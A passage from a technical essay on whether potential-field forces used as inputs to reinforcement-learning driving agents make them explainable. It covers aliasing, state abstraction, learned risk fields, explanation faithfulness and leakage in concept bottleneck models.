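The speed force from the earlier scene is the best candidate. At 28 m/s with a target of 30 m/s, it is 0.067 forward. If a passenger lowers the target to 25 m/s, the force becomes (25 − 28)/25 = −0.12, which points backward. An agent trained only with a target of 30 m/s would have received the same −0.12 whenever it drove at 33.6 m/s. If it learned to slow down in that case, it should also slow down after the target changes, provided its other inputs are the same in both cases. If it also receives its speed as a separate input, the combination of 28 m/s and a speed force of −0.12 is new to it, and its response is less certain.

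Traffic forces are harder to adjust. Suppose an engineer wants a more cautious car and doubles the push from the vehicle ahead. At 40 m, the push rises from 0.0135 to 0.027, its normal value at about 27 m, so a policy that brakes more at 27 m will now brake earlier. At 20 m, doubling gives 0.061, but a single car could produce at most 0.030 during training. The network was not trained on the higher value, so it may not brake harder.

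The relational-grid agent in SUMO shows that adjustment can work for a different kind of input. Its designers built a changeable desired behaviour into training, so the behaviour could later be changed during driving without retraining. An agent that reads forces could be prepared the same way if its designers varied the coefficients during training. Otherwise, they would need to test the altered inputs over the whole range, including the collisions that result, before using a readable force to control the agent.

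### Learning speed, safety and transfer

To find out whether forces help, a researcher would train two agents with the same algorithm, reward, simulator and amount of experience, and change only the input. The agents would need networks of comparable capacity, and each would need several training runs, because results vary with the random starting values. The researcher would compare learning curves, collisions, and performance on roads not used in training.

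The published evidence on agents with fields falls well short of this. The tests that Wang and colleagues summarize vary the traffic, so they show how the whole agent handles denser roads, not how it would perform without the field. Han and colleagues hold DQN fixed and compare networks, so if the transformer does better, the improvement is due to the transformer. Jiang and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that each one helped. This is the best evidence of the three that a field can improve learning, but it comes from a game in which units have no lanes, braking distances or passengers.

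Szőke (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, compared structural, grid, image and graph-based inputs for driving and concluded that the choice of input is crucial for efficient learning. Forces are not among the four kinds he names, so the result is a reason to compare forces with other inputs but doesn't predict how well they would perform.

What an input contains may matter more than its form. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues (2026) simulated cars on a road without lanes. Their program picks an acceleration by simulating many sequences of actions and scoring the outcomes. One version has data only on vehicles in front, while another also has data on vehicles behind. They tested the program at flows of 5,400, 9,400 and 12,000 vehicles an hour. They report that the data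 on vehicles behind had a great effect, because cars began to make room for faster ones approaching from behind.

This test does not quite isolate the effect of the input, because the reward changed too. The reward that Peridis and colleagues use includes a potential field, which subtracts a penalty for every neighbour in the state that is too close. Adding the vehicles behind to the state therefore added them to the reward as well, and some of the improvement may come from the extra penalty. The same problem would arise in any force-based agent whose designer computed both the inputs and the reward from one field, so a fair comparison has to keep the reward fixed.

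*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, makes stronger claims for agents that represent traffic as a graph and learn to navigate risk fields. It credits this approach with "implicit safety guarantees" and with needing far less data than unconstrained end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system goes from sensor data to control. The saving in data is plausible, since an agent that receives a finished field doesn't have to learn to recognize a truck. But a graph-based agent differs from an end-to-end system in much more than the field, and it still depends on separately supplied perception to locate the truck.

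The safety claim is weaker because a field in the agent's state does not restrict what the car does, as a field in a planner or a safety check can. The network may ignore a strong push or respond to it in the wrong way, so any guarantee would have to come from the policy or from another part of the system.

The argument that forces help an agent transfer to new roads is that a push from the lane means the same on any road. Jiang and colleagues had a similar hope for new environments in general. But for driving, none of these studies isolates the effect of forces by taking two agents that differ only in whether they receive forces as inputs and moving both to a new road.

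### Fields predicted by a network

Every field described so far comes from a formula that an engineer can work through by hand. In several recent systems, a neural network produces the field instead, and these systems differ in how much of the formula they keep.

*FlowDrive* (2025) keeps the formula as a definition. It uses a risk field, which is high around obstacles, and a lane field with the height

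$$U_{\text{lane}}=\tfrac12\,k_{\text{lat}}\,d^2+k_{\text{lon}}\,(L-s)$$

where d is the sideways distance to the nearest lane centreline, L the length of the centreline, and s the distance already covered along it. The first term is the familiar valley, with a sideways force of k_lat·d. The second slopes steadily down towards the end of the lane and gives a constant forward pull of k_lon, whatever the car's speed.

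But as the car drives, FlowDrive compresses a bird's-eye view of the scene into features and uses a small network to predict both fields from them, rather than inserting measured distances into this formula. Suppose k_lat is 1 and the car is half a metre off centre, so the formula gives a push of 0.5. If the predicted field has a slope of 0.3, an engineer with an accurate map can tell that the prediction is wrong, but cannot trace the error to a coefficient or a distance, because the network did not calculate the slope from them.

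*Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further and drops the formula's values, because absolute risk scores depend on functions, coefficients and thresholds chosen by hand. Its method, DRiF, uses hand-written safety rules only to form pairs in which one item is riskier than the other, then trains the field to preserve that order. Designers no longer have to decide whether a truck at 20 m should have a height of 9 or 20, but their rules still determine which of two situations counts as riskier.

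An ordering is enough to pick the less risky of two options, but it doesn't fix the size of a force. If U is a field with the right order at every point, then so is g(U) for any increasing function g, and the force becomes

$$-\nabla g(U)=-g'(U)\,\nabla U$$

The force keeps its direction, but its size changes by a factor of g′(U). If g is the cube, a force at height 2 becomes 12 times as strong, and a force at height 0.5 becomes a quarter weaker. Training on order alone provides no way to distinguish these fields. An agent could still use the slope of such a field as an input, but a person could rely only on its sign and could not judge whether a force of 0.5 is large or small.

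DRiF learns the risk field together with a map of the road and the car's plan, using the same bird's-eye features for all three, rather than giving such forces to a reinforcement-learning agent. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA, the paper reports competitive overall performance and consistent improvements in driving score, success rate and collision measures. These gains suggest that learning to rank risks helps a system learn to drive. They don't establish that the planned path follows the displayed field, because two outputs can share features without one determining the other.

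In *Lagrange* (2026), a network calculates an "energy" for any point on the road from the point's coordinates and a summary of the scene. Networks that output a path directly are known to fail by averaging their training examples. If half the examples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path leads straight into it. The energy field is meant to avoid this, since it can have a valley of low energy on each side of the obstacle and a ridge between them. *Lagrange* describes the ridge as infinitely high, but its formula for the energy gives a finite positive number, so the ridge's height depends on the network's output.

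The shape of this field also depends on a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. The model's description of an object influences how high the object's hill is and how quickly it falls away, so even an unfamiliar hazard can repel the car. A written formula could not do this for an object its author never thought of. However, a strong push from a mattress on the road might come from a sound judgement of the danger or from a misleading resemblance, and the size of the push is not enough to tell which.

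Learned fields are not always closer to human driving either. *DRIFT* (2026) computes its field from an equation with published parameters, such as a spread of 12 m along the road and 3 m across it for each source of risk. On recorded traffic, 89% of drivers' lane changes led towards lower risk in this field, against 82% and 78% for two data-driven fields. This measures agreement with drivers' choices, not safety, since a driver who needs an exit may have good reason to move into a busier lane. Still, the result gives designers who want readable forces some reason to keep the formula.

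## What a few forces leave out of the scene

An agent that receives five forces can respond to a difference between two scenes only if that difference changes at least one of the forces. This is often harmless. The forces omit the colour of the car ahead, for example, which should not affect the agent's action. It is harmful when two scenes require different actions but give the agent the same inputs, a problem called aliasing. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a good learned state representation contains everything the agent needs to choose an action from the current state alone.

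Four invented pairs of scenes show where forces fall short of that. They build on the earlier highway scene, in which the agent drives at 28 m/s in the middle of three lanes, 40 m behind a car travelling at 22 m/s. The two scenes in each pair have the same lane, edge and speed forces, so only the push from other cars could distinguish them.

### A close car and a distant one

The Gaussian hill produces the same repulsive force, 0.0135, whether the car ahead is 40 m or 5.6 m away. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the agent would reach the distant car in 6.7 seconds and should ease off or change lane. It would reach the close car in 0.9 seconds and should brake hard.

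More training does not solve this, because the policy has to respond to both scenes in the same way, and training favours the response with the higher average return. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for braking needlessly and 100 for failing to brake for the close car. If the close car accounts for fewer than one in 101 of the occasions when the force is 0.0135, the policy with the highest return doesn't brake, and it hits the close car every time.

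The obvious fix is a monotone potential, whose slope keeps getting steeper as the car gets closer. For example, the exponential potential A·exp(−r/σ), with the same A and σ, gives a force of 0.0068 at 40 m and 0.038 at 5.6 m. This adds no inputs and makes the force easier to read, since a larger number always means a closer car. An inverse-square force also works, but it is 51 times as strong at 5.6 m as at 40 m, and capping it to keep the numbers manageable gives every car within a certain distance the same force.

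Giving the agent the previous force as well is less reliable. As the agent approaches a car, the push rises until the gap shrinks to 20 m, then falls. A falling push can therefore come from either a nearby car getting closer or a distant car pulling away. For example, a car 40 m ahead that pulls away at 13 m/s produces the same force, falling at the same rate, as a car 5.6 m ahead that the agent approaches at 6 m/s.

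### Traffic on both sides

Suppose the agent's car is exactly in the centre of its lane, with the slower car still 40 m ahead. If both neighbouring lanes are empty, the agent can overtake. If each has a car directly alongside, 3.5 m away, a lane change in either direction causes a crash. These two cars exert sideways forces of 0.0086 each in opposite directions, so the total sideways force is zero, the same as when the lanes are empty.

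Using separate inputs for the push from the left and the push from the right keeps the two from cancelling and adds one number. The separate inputs are also easier to read than the total, because 0.0086 on both sides means there is traffic on both sides. The same cancellation happens lengthwise, where a car 40 m behind offsets a car 40 m ahead. Separating front from rear as well gives four inputs for traffic instead of two.

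### One near car and two farther away

Now suppose the push is inverse-square and depends only on the distance ahead. With a strength of 1, one car at 20 m gives 1/20² = 0.0025, and two cars at 28.3 m give 2/28.3², which is also 0.0025. The agent should slow down or change lane if the single car is in its lane, but carry on if the two cars are in the neighbouring lanes and its own lane is clear.

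Using one input per lane distinguishes these scenes and keeps a plain meaning, but it turns one number into three. Taking the strongest push instead of the sum, much as Larsson's highway algorithm does, adds no inputs. The two scenes then give 0.0025 and 0.00125, but the input ignores every car beyond the nearest. Adding a count of the cars ahead takes only one more number and distinguishes one car from two, but not one pair of cars from another. For example, a car at 20 m and a car at 40 m give the same count and the same total as two cars at 25.3 m.

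### A slower leader and one that keeps pace

A force that depends only on position is the same whether the car 40 m ahead travels at 22 m/s or 28 m/s. At constant speeds, an agent driving at 28 m/s would hit the slower car in 6.7 seconds but stay 40 m behind the faster one. The speed force depends on the agent's own speed, but none of the five forces depends on the speed of the car ahead.

The most readable fix is to add the closing speed, 6 m/s or 0, as a separate input. With several cars nearby, the designer must either choose which car's closing speed to include or add one for each car. Building the closing speed into the force requires fewer inputs but combines two quantities in one number. For example, if the push depends on the time to collision, a car 40 m ahead with a closing speed of 6 m/s gives the same push as a car 20 m ahead with a closing speed of 3 m/s. Yet avoiding a collision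 takes steady braking of 0.45 m/s² in the first case and half that in the second.

The third option is to include a short history. After one second at constant speeds, the Gaussian push from the slower leader rises from 0.0135 to 0.0200, while the push from the leader that keeps pace remains at 0.0135. Including the previous step doubles the inputs from five to ten, and a person has to subtract one reading from the other to see how a force has changed. Trumpp and colleagues faced the same problem with their bird's-eye images, where stacking five frames increases the six-layer input to 491,520 numbers. They preferred a recurrent network, which takes one frame at a time and performed better than stacking, but it carries 256 unlabelled numbers from one step to the next. A force-based agent with such a memory would no longer act only on readable inputs.

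### How far the repairs go

Each repair makes the forces more like a list of vehicles, and a short list can be better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses data from 47 people who drove in a three-lane task built on highway-env. It describes each moment with 11 numbers: the driver's own speed and lane and, for each lane, the speed of the car ahead, the gap to it, and the gap to the car behind. These numbers separate all four invented pairs, and most people would find a gap in metres easier to interpret than a force. But the list leaves out the speed of the cars behind, so a car 20 m back in the passing lane looks the same whether it keeps its distance or approaches at 10 m/s.

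A longer list of inputs can leave out more of the scene than a shorter one. The highway setting in *BXRL* (2026) uses 25 numbers, but they cover only the agent's car and the four closest vehicles ahead. Leaving out the vehicles behind matters less in this simulator, where the other fifty vehicles are ahead of the agent, than it would on a real road.

The values in a sorted list also jump when two cars swap places in it. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving*, give an example in which two vehicles are described by two features each and sorted by the first. One vehicle has features (1, 5) and the other (j, 2). As j rises past 1, the list switches from 1, 2, 1, 5 to 1, 5, 1, 2, although nothing on the road has changed abruptly. The policy's output may jump as well. A smooth potential doesn't have this problem,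 which is an advantage of forces.

In *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation*, Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues (2021) build speed into the input in another way, for agents that cross intersections. They divide the 50 m of path ahead of the agent into one-metre patches. For each patch, they calculate when other traffic will occupy it, when it will be free again, when the next vehicle will arrive after that, and when the agent will get there. Some experiments also mark the start of an intersection. All the times assume constant speeds, so a vehicle 30 m from a patch at 10 m/s arrives in 3 seconds. Dividing by the limit of 10 seconds gives an input of 0.3. Each number has a clear meaning, but there are 200 of them, or 250 with the intersection mark, which is too many for a person to take in during a drive.

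| Input | Numbers per step | Two scenes that it does not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Five forces | 5 | A slower leader and one that keeps pace |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* | 11 | A car behind that approaches fast and one that keeps its distance |
| *BXRL* | 25 | A car just behind in the passing lane and an empty lane there |
| Kurzer and colleagues | 200 or 250 | A tight group of cars and a single long vehicle |
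| Trumpp and colleagues, one six-layer frame | 98,304 | A parked car and a moving one |

Kurzer and colleagues deliberately treat two cars on the same path as one if there is no safe gap between them, since the agent has to wait for both anyway. They trained agents on only two of their thirteen scenarios and report that the agents generalized to the others.

### When merging scenes is harmless

A state abstraction is a function that maps each full state to a simpler one, so that several states may end up as the same. Five forces calculated from a complete traffic scene are an example. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier versions of the idea together under five criteria for merging states. The same three researchers restate the criteria and the main results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The criteria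 differ in how much two states must have in common before the abstraction may merge them:

| What merged states have in common | Is the best policy for the merged states also best for the full task? | Does Q-learning on the merged states give an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
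| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the values may not converge if the agent changes its behaviour while learning |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) use the name "model-irrelevance abstraction" for the strictest criterion for grouping states, which requires them to have equal rewards and transitions. Few pairs of traffic scenes would meet it exactly.

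Merging two scenes because they share a best action can make an agent choose wrongly in an earlier scene. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent should hold its speed both in a free-flowing lane, where it will earn 10 points, and in a queue, where it will earn 2, and that an abstraction merges these two scenes. Before reaching either one, the agent must choose between changing lane, which earns nothing at once and leads to the free-flowing lane, and staying put, which earns 1 point at once and leads to the queue. Changing lane is worth 10 points in total and staying is worth 3. But after the merge, both choices lead to what the agent treats as the same scene. Whatever value V it learns for that scene, staying appears to be worth V + 1 and changing lane only V. The agent therefore stays, even though its inputs adequately describe the scene where it makes this choice.

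Walsh and colleagues show a similar failure in a small grid world with four state variables. The best-action criterion kept only the X coordinate, and standard planning with it gave a suboptimal policy. The criterion that also preserves the best action's value kept X and Y, which was enough for an optimal policy. Their results assume a finite set of states, and a DQN has no such guarantee even with a good abstraction.

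The four invented pairs fail the weakest criterion because the best action differs within each pair. No training algorithm can overcome this unless the agent has a memory or further inputs. Published agents that receive fields are less prone to this problem, since one also receives positions and velocities and another receives a grid of the whole road.

In practice, scenes are rarely identical even in value, so a designer needs to know how much small differences matter. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study the merging of states that are only similar. Let ε be the largest difference between two merged states in the value of the same action under the best policy. The loss in expected return is then at most

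$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

When γ is 0.99, this bound is 20,000 times ε. In the default highway task, an agent's reward is at most 0.5 a second before rescaling, so its discounted return could not exceed 50 even if the drive never ended. To guarantee a loss of at most 5, ε would have to be at most 0.00025. The bound proves that small errors cause limited loss, but it is far too loose to certify a set of forces.

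Comparing values is more useful for finding possible omissions. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) counts a yes-or-no concept as relevant to a decision if removing it would merge states that need different actions. In the paper's smallest example, four states form a ring, and only states 1 and 3 earn a reward. An agent given whether the state's number is even earns 9.5. An agent given only whether the number is divisible by three earns 9.1, because it cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2. The paper's algorithm samples states from a trained agent's runs, compares action values, and picks the concepts that best separate states with different values. On reinforcement-learning benchmarks and healthcare tasks, it recovered hand-chosen concept sets and matched or exceeded their performance.

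A designer of force-based agents could borrow this approach by first training an agent on the full vehicle list. Pairs of scenes with nearly equal forces but very different action values would then be likely cases of aliasing. This depends on accurate value estimates, though, and the algorithm used by Raman and colleagues chooses only from candidates supplied in advance, so it could not select closing speed unless someone had included it.

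### Sums that keep every vehicle

Adding up forces loses information about the scene, but some sums lose nothing. Suppose two cars are 20 m and 60 m ahead, or 0.2 and 0.6 after division by 100 m. These distances add up to 0.8, but so do 0.3 and 0.5. The squares add up to 0.40 for the first pair and 0.34 for the second, so the two sums together distinguish the scenes. The sums 0.8 and 0.40 are also enough to recover the first pair of distances, which are the two solutions of z² − 0.8z + 0.12 = 0. For m cars with one measurement each, the sums of the first m powers are enough to recover every measurement. Such a mapping is called injective, which means that different scenes always give different results.

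Duan and colleagues use this fact in a state representation for driving. A neural network encodes each vehicle as a list of numbers, and the program adds the lists together. The total has the same length for any number of vehicles and does not depend on their order. They warn that if the sum is not injective, two different driving scenes can give the policy the same input and so impair safety. They state that an injective sum exists if the encoding has at least

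$$N d_1+1$$

numbers, where N is the maximum number of vehicles and d₁ the number of measurements per vehicle. For 20 vehicles with five measurements each, that is 101.

The proof takes power sums of each measurement separately, and *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) points out that separate sums do not show which values belong together. Suppose that one car is 20 m ahead at 22 m/s and another is 60 m ahead at 30 m/s. If the two cars swap speeds, every power sum of the distances and every power sum of the speeds stays the same. But an agent driving at 28 m/s would reach the nearer car in 3.3 seconds in the first scene and never reach it in the second. Multiplying each car's distance by its speed and adding the results distinguishes the scenes, giving 2,240 in the first and 1,920 in the second. So a sum can keep all the information,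 but the proof does not establish that 101 numbers are enough.

A plain sum of forces has the same structure as this representation, except that the designer fixes the encoding and each car contributes only two numbers, a lengthwise push and a sideways push. Two totals cannot preserve the positions and speeds of 20 cars. Duan and colleagues note that training may also find an encoding that gives different scenes the same values, and that the policy can still come as close as desired to the target because some differences between scenes don't matter to the decision. A few forces could suffice for the same reason, if the differences they omit are irrelevant.

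Their experiments don't establish how much this matters in traffic, because they used supervised learning to train networks to imitate six artificial functions of up to 20 vehicles, with no driving task. With a fixed number of vehicles, the learned sum reduced the average error by 62.2% compared with a sorted list. It also replaced named measurements with 101 unnamed numbers, a serious drawback for a designer who chose forces because people can read them.

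### Causes that no force can name

Suppose the agent, 40 m behind the slower car, speeds up and has to brake hard a few seconds later. The log for the first moment contains a speed force of 0.067 forward and a push of 0.0135 backward from the car ahead. An engineer could explain the acceleration as a response to the larger forward force. That explanation may accurately describe what the policy did, but it can't include the closing speed of 6 m/s, which made speeding up a mistake, so someone who reads only the forces would find nothing wrong.

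If an agent has no memory and all its inputs are listed, a fact that changes none of them cannot have affected its action at that moment. An engineer can therefore tell, without studying the network, that this agent did not respond to the leader's brake lights, which change none of its inputs. A response to the brake lights would be much harder to rule out if the input were a camera image.

Facts that the forces omit can still shape the policy during training. In the invented case of the close and distant cars, a force of 0.0135 usually came from a distant car during training, so the agent does not brake at that force. The full reason for its behaviour includes how often each scene occurred in training, which none of the five forces measures.

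Omissions matter more in complicated traffic. Li and colleagues argue in their survey of motion planning that lane changes, merging and intersections require an agent to understand priority and possible future conflicts, which physical measurements alone may not capture. A car approaching from the right exerts the same position-based push whether it has the right of way or a stop sign. If the agent yields, the explanation in both cases is "a push from the right".

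The designer's choice of coefficients also determines what counts as danger before the agent learns anything. With a length scale σ of 20 m, the slower car 40 m ahead exerts a repulsive force of 0.0135. With σ at 10 m, the force is 0.00013, about a hundredth as much, and the car would barely figure in an explanation based on the forces. Even with σ at 20 m, a car right alongside the agent exerts only 0.0086, less than the car 40 m ahead. A reader who assumes that a larger force means greater danger would be wrong about which car to watch during a lane change.

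Designers may also add hypothetical dangers. Kurzer and colleagues assume that a vehicle travelling at the speed limit fills any stretch of lane hidden from the agent, and they encode it the same way as a visible one. This is a sensible precaution, but an explanation may then refer to an approaching vehicle that isn't there.

A network can correct some of these choices by giving an input more or less weight, but it cannot separately reweight vehicles whose forces are added into one input. If the designer gives a truck a hill of height 2 and a motorcycle a hill of height 1, one truck pushes as hard as two motorcycles at the same distance. The agent receives only the sum, so even if it crashes into motorcycles during training, it has no input that would let it give them more room than trucks.

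## What "explainable" can mean, and what readable inputs prove

Even if a designer repairs all these omissions, so that the forces distinguish any two scenes that call for different actions, whether the agent is explainable depends on what "explainable" means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties, often without defining it, and argued that they should define the term before claiming that a model is interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

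### Properties of the model

Readable inputs are the least demanding property. They require only that a person can interpret each input's name, sign and size, however the inputs are then processed, so a linear rule and a network with a billion weights can both have them.

Lipton's term "simulatability" applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time, though Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective. Size matters more here than the type of model, and he argues that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. Reading a whole model can also take much more work than running it once. A full decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions contains 1,023 questions, but each decision requires answering only ten.

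Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a linear steering rule, for example, the weight on the lane force is the amount of steering per unit of force. Lipton warns that such weights can mislead, because they depend on which other inputs the model has. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. He adds that heavily engineered inputs can disqualify a model, which is a problem for forces because a designer engineers every one. Each of the five forces in the invented scene can be explained in a sentence. One of the fields for heavy vehicles uses a force that depends on speed to the power of 6.687, which is much less intuitive.

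Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is about training. One can prove that training converges to a unique solution for linear models, but not for deep networks. The later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* instead applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny, a definition that any network with published weights might meet. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) ranks the properties, so that a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. Under Lipton's definition, this ranking is doubtful for driving agents, because a person can work out a short linear rule by hand even if nobody can prove that reinforcement learning would arrive at the same rule twice.

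| Property | Network with two hidden layers of 64 units, reading five forces | Linear rule reading the same forces |
|---|---|---|
| Readable inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Simulatable | No | Yes |
| Decomposable | Only the inputs | Yes, if the formulas for the forces are simple |
| Algorithmically transparent, in Lipton's sense | No | Not in general, if reinforcement learning sets the weights |

### Explanations after the fact

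A post-hoc explanation may be a sentence, a highlighted picture or a similar past case, and it need not reveal how the model works. Lipton points out that people explain their own actions this way, since nobody can inspect the calculations in a brain. He also describes a system in which a reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions and a second model puts the agent's states into words. The second model is trained on human players' explanations, so its sentences may sound right without describing how the agent chose its actions.

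Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this program because the odd highlights would warn them of errors, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So neither people's approval of an explanation nor their performance with it can measure its faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, since a plausible explanation can convince people even when the model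 is wrong.

Readable forces make it easy to write plausible explanations. Most people who read the log will be satisfied with "The car steered right because the lane pushed it right." But a program could produce that sentence by naming the largest force in the direction of the turn, without examining the network.

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly. Researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and must therefore differ from it on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs. For a driving agent, an explanation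 might be faithful on an open highway but not in merging traffic.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions should not rely on post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would make the original model unnecessary. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

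A model can closely match another model's predictions without calculating them the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal history. In Rudin's view, COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, and the journalists' model described a trend in COMPAS's predictions, not how COMPAS calculates them.

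Her remedy is to restrict the model itself to a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms. A lighter restriction is monotonicity. For example, a monotonic driving network could brake harder as the push from the car ahead grows, but never more gently.

Rudin rejects as a myth the common objection that simple models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results mattered more, because it led the team to correct errors in the data and revise false assumptions.

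Forces are meaningful inputs in Rudin's sense, so her argument suggests that a designer who has already computed five of them may gain little from a neural network. But her evidence comes mostly from prediction, where the model's output usually doesn't determine its next input. A driving policy changes the scene with every action, so small errors can build up. Only driving experiments can settle whether simpler policies, such as decision trees, do as well as neural networks.

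Jacovi and Goldberg agree that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful, but they warn against trusting a model just because its designers call it inherently interpretable. Researchers called attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input, inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on whether those weights explain the network's predictions. Any claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs testing, including claims about force-based agents.

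### The argument for force-based agents

Written out in full, the argument that readable forces make an agent explainable has three premises:

1. Each input means what its name suggests.
2. The policy acts on nothing else.
3. With so few inputs, a person can tell how the policy uses them.

If all three are true, a person can say why the agent acted as it did. Designers can often ensure the first two, but those do not guarantee the third.

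### Whether inputs mean what their names suggest

The first premise holds when a written formula produces the forces. An engineer who knows that the car is half a metre left of centre can recalculate the lane force of 0.5, and training cannot change the formula. If a faulty sensor supplies the wrong offset, the error is in the measurement.

When a neural network estimates the forces from images, their meaning depends on how the network learned them. The closest research is on concept bottleneck models, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines as two functions in sequence. The first maps the raw input to named concepts, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs, and the second makes a prediction, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. A network that estimates forces, followed by a policy that takes only those forces as input, has the same structure. The concepts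 are often yes-or-no labels, but *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that the framework extends easily to continuous quantities.

There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, the concept network learns first, and the predictor then learns from its estimates. In joint training, both learn together by minimizing

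$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}$$

where the two terms measure errors in the prediction and in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. A joint model can therefore accept slightly wrong concepts if they improve the prediction.

The result is leakage, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as learned values encoding information from outside the set of concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. They gave each model only one of ten clinical concepts and compared it with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the true value of that concept. If the bottleneck worked, no model should have done much better than its oracle. The jointly trained models beat the oracle for all ten concepts, with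 an error of 0.49 against the oracle's 0.62 for the first and 0.44 against 0.80 for the tenth. Each learned concept value carried information about the knee that its label did not cover. Independently trained models stayed much closer to the oracle, and the researchers suggest that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

Leakage can occur even if the concept network learns without any knowledge of the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) with images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no and couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, given only the concept network's two confidence values, got odd or even right 69% of the time, against an expected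 50%. The confidence that a digit is a 4 depends on how far its image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it varies with the digit's shape even when the answer is always no.

Another of their experiments resembles the problem of a missing force. Three independent yes-or-no facts determined the right answer, but the model had named concepts for only two. An ordinary network given the true values of those two scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two named values also encoded information about the third fact.

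The same could happen with forces. Suppose an estimator trained jointly with the policy outputs a lane force of 0.50 when the car ahead keeps pace and 0.51 when the agent is closing on it. An engineer would dismiss the 2% difference as noise, but the policy could learn to brake at 0.51. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance. Correcting 0.51 to the true 0.50 by hand could do harm, since it would remove the policy's only sign that the gap is closing. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that such corrections may reduce accuracy in models with leakage.

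Rounding each force to one decimal place would remove this signal, but it would also turn the push of 0.0135 from the car ahead into zero. Coarser information doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than they expected.

Some evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that leakage does not always give agents a large advantage. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained agents with concept bottlenecks both jointly and sequentially in a simulated cooking task. The two kinds of agent earned comparable rewards, which suggests that the joint agents had not gained an unfair advantage by misusing their concepts. But as the digit experiment shows, sequential training can leak too, so comparable rewards don't prove that either kind of agent was free of leakage.

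### Whether the policy acts on nothing else

An engineer can check the second premise by tracing every connection into the policy. The premise is false if the policy has inputs other than the forces, as in Wang and colleagues' highway agent, which also receives positions and velocities.

It can also fail when the readable quantities are not inputs. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four kinds of concept model. On a measure of how much extra information the concepts carry about the answer, a standard concept bottleneck scores 0.0523 and an energy-based version, ECBM, scores 0.0017. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its low score isn't evidence of a better bottleneck.

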